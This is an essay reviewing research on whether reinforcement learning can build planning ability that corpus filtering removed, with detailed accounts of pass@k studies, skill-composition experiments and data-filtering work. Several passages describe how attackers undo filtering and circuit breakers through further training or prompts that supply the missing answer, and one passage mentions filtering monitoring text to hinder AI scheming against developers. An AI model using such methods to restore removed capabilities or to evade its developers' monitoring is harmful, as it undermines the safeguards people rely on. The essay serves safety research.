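A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks that would take a person 16 hours, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work reliably. The estimates for long tasks are also uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

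The figures are much lower for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data from OpenAI and Google show that METR's chart badly overstates real capability. A fairer reading is that the company data and the chart measure different things, since tasks with automatic scoring tend to be tidier than everyday research.

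Time horizons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Between one model and the next, developers change the pretraining, the later training and the software that connects the model to its tools.

Marcus attributes much of the more recent gain to tools such as code interpreters and to programs that check a model's work. He may well be right, but reinforcement learning could still account for part of that gain, because developers also use it to teach models to work with such tools.

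Progress in language models fits fairly well with what reinforcement learning would produce. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and so supply a reward. Models did much worse on METR's newer tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. But better tools would produce some of the same pattern, because a model can also test its own work and try again when the answer is checkable.

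## What the pretrained model must supply before reinforcement learning can work

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics may have come from an ability already latent in the base model, which is the model that pretraining produced. This possibility leads to the main objection to premise 3, the claim that planning ability doesn't depend on decision theory being in the corpus. Perhaps reinforcement learning only makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The corpus would then limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a developer could limit planning by choosing the corpus carefully.

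### What a model can do occasionally

Researchers test this by letting a model try each problem many times. Their usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected score on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000.

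Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. They mainly tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, with similar comparisons on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

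A small example shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one of them 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, while its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this pattern to the training objective in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Maximising the average reward can push some problems towards certain success and others towards certain failure.

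Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' scores. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests, so guessing is almost useless.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning stays within the limits of their base models. The one method they found that did extend those limits was training a model on worked solutions from a stronger one. They also argue that the trained models' solutions were already ones the base model was likely to write, but they based this on only two problems with 16 solutions each. The pass@k results are much stronger evidence.

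These results concern problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggest that training might do more if the model could act, see what happened and act again. Premise 2 is about this kind of training.

A good score at large k is also little comfort to someone who hopes to limit planning. A model that carries out a long plan once in 256 attempts is of little use, because real tasks often allow only one attempt, and when they allow more, somebody has to recognise the one that worked. Raising that model's success rate to nine in ten would greatly change what it can do, even if every successful plan was already possible. To prevent this, a filter would have to remove the occasional successes too.

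### Planning and execution

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) make the objection more specific in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*. They split problem-solving into planning the steps, executing them and verifying the result, and examined the first two. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, then collected 64 attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a set of high-school mathematics problems.

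Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each attempt with a summary of the correct solution. An attempt had a valid plan if it included all the essential steps. The team then measured how often the model being tested carried out the steps correctly when its plan was valid.

Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. It failed mainly because it made errors in executing the plan, and GRPO improved execution at all three model sizes while changing planning less. Some of the errors GRPO reduced were very basic. In one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of a correct answer depended heavily on whether it wrote "unit" or "block", although this made no difference to the mathematics.

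The gains also came on problems the models could already solve some of the time. On the test set, GRPO didn't make any previously unsolved problem solvable within 64 attempts. Qin and colleagues call this limit a coverage wall and attribute it to weak planning.

This result is good evidence that practice improves execution, but weak evidence against premise 2, because the planning involved was easy. Most MATH-500 problems have one standard approach with three or four steps, and the models usually found it before training, so reinforcement learning had little planning left to improve. Qin and colleagues suspect that planning would be much harder on advanced competition problems. Practice might still improve planning on tasks where models plan badly.

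The team also built an artificial task in which a model searches a tree of possible solutions. In this task, reinforcement learning could overcome the limit if the model could try new actions and apply them to problems with a similar structure.

### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that results like Yue's come from testing models on problems they can already solve. When a model already succeeds fairly often, reinforcement learning puts little pressure on it to learn anything new. They therefore invented a task that pretraining could not have covered.

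Researchers wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "balloon" into "balon" and then "nolab". The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct worked examples to teach it what each function does. They then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only a correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning.

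Accuracy on problems with three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and with four functions from 1% to 15%, even though the model had practised only on pairs of functions. Its advantage over the starting model also grew with more attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found that the advantage shrank. On problems with five functions, it grew from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 points at pass@1024. On the easiest problems, it still shrank with more attempts.

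Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on problems with three or more functions stayed near zero. Repeatedly training the model to copy its own correct solutions to the two-function problems never raised its accuracy on three functions above 2.6%. This is surprising, because Wang, Shen and colleagues proved that the simplest policy gradient amounts to imitating the model's own successes. The reinforcement learning method used here also lowered the probability of failed attempts and sampled new attempts after every update, which probably explains much of the difference.

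The skill carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle in which a player might make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks received reinforcement learning only on the string functions. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. A model with the same training on strings but no grounding in Countdown failed completely at Countdown.

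Yuan and colleagues have therefore shown that practice can produce combinations that the starting model almost never produced, but only from parts it already had. Llama's training text presumably also included many computer programs that apply one function to the result of another, so it contained the general idea of combining functions, even if it didn't contain these combinations.

Results from other experiments differ on how much preparation a model needs. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately, often to above 69% accuracy on each, rarely enabled a model to solve problems that needed both. This fits Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions, because the training included no combined problems in either case. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their findings. Its models had to solve a chain of small algebra problems,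 passing each result to the next. Although the models could solve each part, practice on chains with three to five parts helped only if they had first studied examples with two parts.

The most likely explanation is the difficulty of the first training problems. Llama could sometimes solve a two-function problem, so training on pairs produced some rewards from the start. A model that has never seen two parts joined may get no reward if its training starts with chains of three.

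Wang, Li and colleagues point out that long problems can also become solvable when a model gets better at the individual steps. If a task has five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it completes the task 16.8% of the time. They trained models only on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, and success on problems with up to five operations closely followed the product of the success rates for the steps. They treat a task with a 0.24% success rate as impossible for the model, which is too strict, since 128 attempts would produce at least one success about 27% of the time.

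This route requires a model that can already combine steps, as these models apparently could. If the model struggles to combine steps, practice on combined problems seems much more useful. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that such practice also improves the separate skills, while practicing those skills separately may not improve the model's ability to combine them. Its example is an agent that can look up the weather and edit a calendar but has to use the result of one call to choose the next.

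Reinforcement learning can also change how a model solves a problem. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer only on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, then rewarded it for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut and reuse it on other problems. Whether these shortcuts appeared depended on how the pretraining data organised the steps. A similar effect appeared in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, when it was trained with reinforcement learning to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training.

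Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that practice on Countdown carried over to larger puzzles and to solutions with a structure the models hadn't practised. The models learned to split a puzzle into two parts of similar size before they learned long chains in which each calculation depends on another, and some of those chains remained difficult.

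### Eliciting or creating an ability

Researchers often frame this dispute as whether reinforcement learning elicits abilities or creates them. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define both terms by what a model can produce in a realistic number of attempts. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within that range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range. The limit on attempts matters because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense it can already produce any plan.

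Where training includes a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives a response y the probability

q(y) = p₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀ is the probability under the original model, R is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the odds of success are multiplied by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A plan that works once in 10,000 attempts would then work 69% of the time. One that works once in a million attempts would reach only 2%.

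By this calculation, training can make a rare, accidental behaviour normal without going beyond what the original model could produce. But the formula describes the best possible policy under the penalty, and an actual training run first has to find a success. Many developers use a very weak penalty or none, so the formula places almost no limit on their training. Their training is limited instead by whether the model ever succeeds during it, the same obstacle that stopped the agent in the A/B example.

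The choice between the two words therefore matters less for filtering than it might seem. Whichever word one uses, reinforcement learning can amplify the rare successes of a filtered model, but a model that never succeeds needs help before reinforcement learning can work.

### Problems just beyond the model's range

Ordinary corpora are too large for anyone to know everything a model was trained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoids this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on text the researchers generated.

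The text consisted of arithmetic word problems with solutions. A problem might describe how the numbers of lions and elephants in several zoos depend on one another, then ask for one of those numbers. The model had to work out which quantities it needed and in what order to calculate them. The team measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every step and the result were right.

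In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained copies of it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty for each copy.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which the model already knew well, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. This matches Yue and colleagues' result. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, where the original model scored close to zero. When the model practised directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations, its reward barely rose because it succeeded too rarely to learn.

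The benefit also depended on how many of the harder problems the pretraining text contained. When problems near the top of the 2–10 range made up 20% of the text, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on the hardest test problems by more than 22 points. The model started out better and gained less when pretraining had covered the harder problems more thoroughly.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could apply what it knew in an unfamiliar setting. They pretrained new models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a varying share of problems about teachers and schools. The school problems each had only two operations. Afterward, they gave every model the same reinforcement learning, half on zoo problems and half on school problems, with up to 20 operations in both.

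The models failed to learn the school problems when these made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, the models learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Simple examples from the new setting were therefore enough, as long as the model had learned to handle long problems in another setting.

The models in the 0% condition may have lacked facts more than the ability to plan. The problems leave some relationships unstated, for example that a city's total number of schools is the sum of its elementary, high and medical schools. A model that has never read about schools has to guess this before it can get any problem right.

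The 1% threshold does not apply generally. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 0.1% was enough when the school problems in pretraining covered all levels of difficulty, even if the later practice included no school problems. The percentages are also hard to apply to larger models. In a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 15 billion tokens, more than the 10 billion the team used to pretrain each model.

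A mixture of mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, with the same total computing budget. A filter would therefore also have to cover the mid-training text.

### Having the parts and finding the whole

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by proposing that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on two properties of the starting model. Full-solution support is how often the model already produces a complete successful solution. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each component skill, or primitive, when told which one to use. Qu estimates coverage by the model's success rate on its weakest primitive, since one missing skill can make the whole solution fail.

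If a model has the parts of a solution and can reliably join them, reinforcement learning makes its existing solutions more reliable, which Qu calls the amplification regime. A model that has the parts but rarely joins them is composition-limited. It can improve a great deal, but only if it sometimes finds a complete solution. A model that lacks some of the parts is acquisition-limited and probably needs further teaching before reinforcement learning can help.

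Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G turns 47215 into 72154 and then 02154. Each problem combined both operations in a sequence of two to four steps. Three small models received different training, then the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table gives their accuracy on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

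| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
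| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After lessons in F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Two of them then learned nothing from reinforcement learning, but a hundred examples of combinations were enough to change that. This supports the explanation for *Select and Improve*, that a model can have every component skill and still never earn a reward.

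Gemma was the exception. Qu checked its training logs and found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those successes were apparently enough for learning to start. A developer who tested the filtered model on the 150 other problems would have seen no successes and might have wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning couldn't help it.

A hundred combinations greatly helped the models that had learned both operations, F and G, but didn't help those that had learned only F. After 300 combinations, the models that had learned only F could use G inside a longer solution but still failed when asked to perform it alone. A test of separate skills can therefore miss a skill that a model has. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support does.

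The task is tiny, and real planning rarely divides into parts so neatly. Still, the results suggest that filtering would prevent planning ability only if it made complete successes so rare that the model never produced one during reinforcement learning, and if nobody supplied a few hundred examples afterwards.

### The habits that practice builds on

A model's training text may also supply ways of working that help with many tasks. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%.

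The team looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking intermediate results, backtracking from approaches that aren't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already did these things more often than Llama, and its improvement coincided with more checking and backtracking.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the team first trained Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached wrong answers worked equally well. Meaningless filler of the same length did not help, so the benefit didn't come just from writing longer answers.

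When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. Working backwards is the basic method of dynamic programming, so in this game reward favoured habits that draw less on textbook methods. The result could easily differ in a game whose end is easier to analyse than its beginning.

The filtered-corpus experiment is the most relevant to the question about filtering. Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to sort pages from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web text, by whether they showed the four habits. They made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the habits and one with very little of them, and had the same model rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on the set rich in the habits, Llama improved as much as Qwen during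 reinforcement learning, but after the set with little of them it improved only slightly.

This is good evidence that the choice of text can affect how much a model learns from practice. The experiment added text to a model already trained on an ordinary corpus, so it did not show what happens when a developer removes the habits from the start. The two sets may also have differed in other ways after the rewriting. But the experiment suggests that the habits matter and that restoring them takes little text, since 8.3 million tokens is less than a millionth of the K2 pretraining corpus.

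### Dependence on the corpus and dependence on decision theory

The objection is right that a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from reward, and that its corpus affects whether it does. Planning in language models therefore depends on the corpus in a general way. Premise 3 is the narrower claim that it doesn't depend on the decision theory in the corpus. Similarly, someone who had never encountered a story could hardly write a novel, but that doesn't mean novelists need to read literary theory.

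Most of these experiments can't show whether the starting model must have been trained on decision theory. Yue, Qin, Yuan and Qu all started with models that had gone through ordinary pretraining, which presumably included some decision theory. None of them compared such a model with one pretrained without it. Their results show what a starting model must be able to do, but not which texts it learned this from.

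The experiments by Zhang and Abdulsalam are more relevant, because they trained models from scratch on artificial text that contained no decision theory. Zhang's models still learned through reward to solve longer problems than any in that text, and Abdulsalam's model developed its own shortcuts. This counts against the idea that a model needs the theory before practice can extend its reasoning. The support for premise 3 is limited, because choosing the order of calculations is only a small part of planning. The models didn't have to deal with chance or decide whether to give up a reward now for a larger one later.

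Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown examples showed useful habits without explaining why they are useful, and even the examples with wrong answers were enough to help Llama improve. But Llama had already been trained on an ordinary corpus, so explanations in that corpus could still have contributed.

The case for specific dependence would be strongest if decision theory supplied a component that practice can't discover and other texts don't contain, just as G was missing from the models that had learned only F. For example, a task might give a reward only after a calculation that no agent would find by chance. The Sokoban and bandit agents learned what they needed without reading anything, so this is unlikely for planning in general, though it could still be true of particular tasks.

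A direct test would require training three models from scratch: one on an ordinary corpus, one on a corpus without decision theory, and one on a corpus missing an equal amount of unrelated mathematics, in case removing any technical text does harm. The developers would have to filter each model's mid-training text in the same way as its pretraining corpus, give all three models the same reinforcement learning, and repeat the procedure several times. They would then compare the models on unfamiliar tasks with many steps.

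Premise 3 would be false if the model without decision theory planned clearly worse than the other two and further practice didn't close the gap. If further practice did close it, the theory would have made learning faster without being necessary, and filtering it out would only delay the ability. A fourth model, trained with the theory but without examples of people planning, would test whether the examples matter more than the theory. If that model alone fell behind, planning would depend on the examples in the corpus, and premise 3 would still be true.

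## What filtering removes, and whether planning could be removed

Nobody appears to have run a test of this kind, so the best guide to what a filter for decision theory would do is how filters have worked on other subjects. Filters for biology and medicine have worked well. Filtered models lost most of the targeted knowledge, kept nearly all their other abilities, and did not easily relearn the missing material. If planning were like virology in this respect, a developer could reasonably hope to filter it out.

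### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that searched the corpus for telltale terms, then passed the documents it flagged to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples. They filtered both the pretraining and mid-training text, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of what remained.

The team tested these models on questions such as which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Models can easily exploit patterns in multiple-choice answers (always picking the longest scored 46% on the original test), so the team also had them rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They matched an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

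The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed topic, but the models remained resistant throughout. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. The models saw about one token for every 1,800 in their original training, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The team suspects that an attacker would have more trouble getting the text, since the datasets and tests they borrowed for this work had cost more than $200,000 to make.

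Training on encyclopedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is an alternative method that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever it processes dangerous text.

Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence stopped an attack that combined further training with a prompt containing the answer. A filter for decision theory would be even more vulnerable, because the standard results are short and public. The UCB formula fits on one line, and an agent with a search engine could look it up.

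Developers can strengthen filtering with other measures during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents full of false biology, but this often raised the models' test scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with medicine. Between ordinary training steps on a filtered corpus, they ran steps that trained the model to predict medical text badly. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did after filtering alone.

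### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used a four-step method to filter individual tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology.

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one theme, and picked out 600 features to do with medicine.
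2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count and not just "catheter".
3. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.
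4. They ran the classifier over the corpus. In one version of the filter, the new model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training in predicting them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them.

The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. It scored a little worse than an unfiltered model in biology and the same as that model in other subjects.

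The best-known result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for this model. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford measured the filtered model's loss on medical text, meaning how badly it predicts that text. They then estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

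The slowdown was more than 7,000-fold when a placeholder replaced the medical tokens, and about 30-fold when the filter dropped whole documents. In a series of models like this one, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated from larger models and is best read as "several thousand".

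Token filtering was also much harder to undo than a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining, but the difference was far smaller than 7,000-fold. When Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on medical papers, the filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the model treated with unlearning to catch up with an unfiltered model.

Filtering was more effective on larger models, which is encouraging for its use on frontier models. But Rathi and Radford tested no model above 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that a much more capable model might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses.

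### Whether planning is like these targets

The answer to the question about viral vectors appears in a limited number of documents, which mostly use specialist vocabulary, and a model can't work it out by reading about something else. Planning appears in many more documents, often in everyday words, because people show it whenever they write out the steps of doing something. A model can therefore learn it from text on many subjects.

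Even when a text doesn't explain how to plan, a model can predict its later parts better if it can work out what the early steps are for. A recipe has the cook chill the butter long before the pastry needs it. A program opens a connection on line 10 because line 200 will use it. A proof may begin with a lemma whose purpose is unclear until the last page. In a chess record, a player may move a rook to a file that opens five moves later. In a novel, a thief befriends the night watchman in the second chapter to prepare for a later robbery.

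Planning has no equivalent of the terms that identified biology documents. The obvious candidates would be phrases such as "before", "so that" and "in order to", and a search for those would match most of the corpus.

Planning is also much easier to restore than knowledge of biology. Training on encyclopedia articles did not bring back the biology that O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out, so a developer could keep training the model for other purposes without undoing the filter. But almost any long task gives a model practice at planning. Reinforcement learning on software repair is therefore closer to the team's attack on the filter than to that harmless retraining, and it doesn't need the expensive specialist text that they thought might hinder an attacker.

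O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from tendencies, and suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge because only a small part of the corpus teaches it. Filtering has worked less well on tendencies such as writing abusive text, and models trained on text without abuse have sometimes been easier to trick into harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Planning is a skill and fits neither category neatly, but it resembles a tendency in that models don't learn it from any one small part of the corpus.

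Decision theory itself is a much better target for filtering. Newcomb's problem, the Bellman equation and the arguments about how an agent should treat its copies have distinctive vocabularies, and most of the detailed discussion is in textbooks, papers and a few websites. A good filter would probably leave a model unable to explain them. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about how developers test and monitor AI systems, to make it harder for a model to scheme against its developers. They expect their results to carry over, and they are probably right for facts of that sort.

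### Tracing reasoning back to the corpus

The claim that planning is spread throughout the corpus rests so far on examples. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide some measurements for a simpler skill, school mathematics. For two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had contributed to particular answers.

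The direct way to find out what a document contributed is to train the model again without it, which is hopelessly expensive for 5 million documents. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ is the model's adjustable numbers and L is its loss on the document, so −∇L is the direction in which training on that document pushes those numbers. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f is the direction that raises f fastest. If the two directions broadly agree after the correction, the document made the answer more likely.

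For each model, the team used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then looked at the 500 most influential documents for each question. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these documents included the answer to 55% of the factual questions, but they included the answer to a reasoning question only twice. For the larger model, they never included the answer to a reasoning question. The sample did contain answers to many of the individual steps.

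The documents that influenced reasoning tended to demonstrate a procedure. If a document helped with one slope question, it usually helped with the others too, even though the numbers differed. For the larger model, the 100 most influential documents for each of the 20 slope questions included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents ten times as often as expected by chance.

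These results support the argument against filtering in one way, because a model can learn a procedure from worked examples, and the same kinds of text help with many questions. A filter that removed every page containing the answer to a test question would therefore miss most of the text the model learned from to answer it.

The findings of Ruis and colleagues also give some reason to think that filtering could remove part of a model's planning ability. Some of the influential documents stated the formula for a slope, as a textbook does. Similarly, an explanation of dynamic programming may well be among the documents that most help a model solve a dynamic programming problem. Ruis and colleagues also found that documents that influenced answers to one kind of reasoning question mostly did not influence answers to other kinds. They did not find a common set of documents that teaches reasoning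 in general. Planning might likewise be a collection of separate procedures, some of which a filter could remove.

Both readings have limits. The team examined 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training text, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more. They think this unlikely because the documents they found were plainly relevant. They also studied only short calculations in which nothing is uncertain and no choice has lasting consequences.

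Models may also learn skills useful for planning from text that has nothing to do with planning. A filter that sorts text by topic would leave such text in, so this could be a harder problem than scattered examples. *Procedural Pretraining* describes training models first on sequences produced by simple formal rules, such as strings of correctly balanced brackets. This raised accuracy at finding a particular item in a long text from 10% to 98%. Remembering which brackets are still open is a little like remembering which subgoals are unfinished, though nobody has shown that the skill carries over to planning.

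### A filter broad enough for planning

A developer who tried to filter planning out of the training text would have to drop software, since programs are plans for a machine to carry out, and most mathematics beyond statements of results. The filter would also have to remove instruction manuals, travel guides, business correspondence, military and political history, and medical case notes in which a doctor orders a test before choosing a treatment. Most fiction would go, along with most journalism about people pursuing goals, leaving text that mostly resembles a gazetteer or a dictionary.

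Token filtering would make removing planning a little less destructive, because it could keep a recipe's ingredients and remove the method. But it can't keep the useful content when that content is the plan itself. Planning is closely tied to nearly everything people want from an agent, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a beneficial one, as attacking computers is to defending them.

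Rathi and Radford's experiments also suggest that a filter for planning would work badly. When they deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made their filter much less effective. A classifier for planning would make many errors, because even people would disagree about whether a paragraph shows planning or just a sequence of events.

One remedy for poor classifiers is to filter so aggressively that almost nothing unwanted gets through. The most aggressive filters tested removed half of all tokens. A large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects, because the remaining text also covers them, but filtering this heavily made performance worse on everything. The remedy also depends on the permitted subjects being more widespread than the forbidden one. Planning is more widespread than the permitted subjects, so the redundancy that lets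 a model recover its general knowledge from half a corpus would also let it recover planning.

Rathi and Radford recall an early example of how little text a model may need to learn something. GPT-2, a model from 2019, was trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase, and researchers could get some basic French out of it. If stray quotations can teach part of a language, a filter meant to remove planning would have to be very thorough.

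A narrower filter that removed transcripts of agents at work, or text showing habits such as checking and backtracking, could still delay a model's ability to plan, but it would have nothing to do with decision theory.

### Models that have read only old books

Vintage language models, which learn only from historical text, are trained on very little decision theory. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest they know of, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a second model, with the same design and the same amount of computation, on modern web pages.

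Most of the formal theory of decision-making was published too late to be in talkie's corpus. Frank Ramsey's essay on deriving probabilities and utilities from a person's choices appeared in 1931, just after the cutoff. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their axioms for expected utility in the 1940s, and Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. But the corpus still contains a great deal about planning and good decisions, because expected value is centuries old and people had written about insurance, gambling, chess and military strategy long before 1931.

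ricdomolm, an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has trained both twins to repair software. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm reports that the vintage model learned from 100,000 recorded repair attempts, in which an agent reads files, edits code and runs tests. It then solved 4.48% of 446 real repair tasks, averaged over five runs. The web-trained twin, trained with the same recipe, solved 5.75% over three runs, according to *talkie-web-coder*.

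The vintage model, trained on no text about computers, came within about six tasks of the modern one, which was trained on the web, and the difference may be due to chance. The vintage model solved between 16 and 23 tasks per run. The modern one solved 31 in its best run and 23 in each of the others.

The comparison can't show that the missing decades of text, including decision theory, make no difference to planning, mainly because both models learned by copying the actions of other AI agents. Those agents had been trained on modern text, so the vintage model could have picked up any benefit of decision theory from their examples. Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison also doesn't test the argument against filtering, which is about what reinforcement learning adds.

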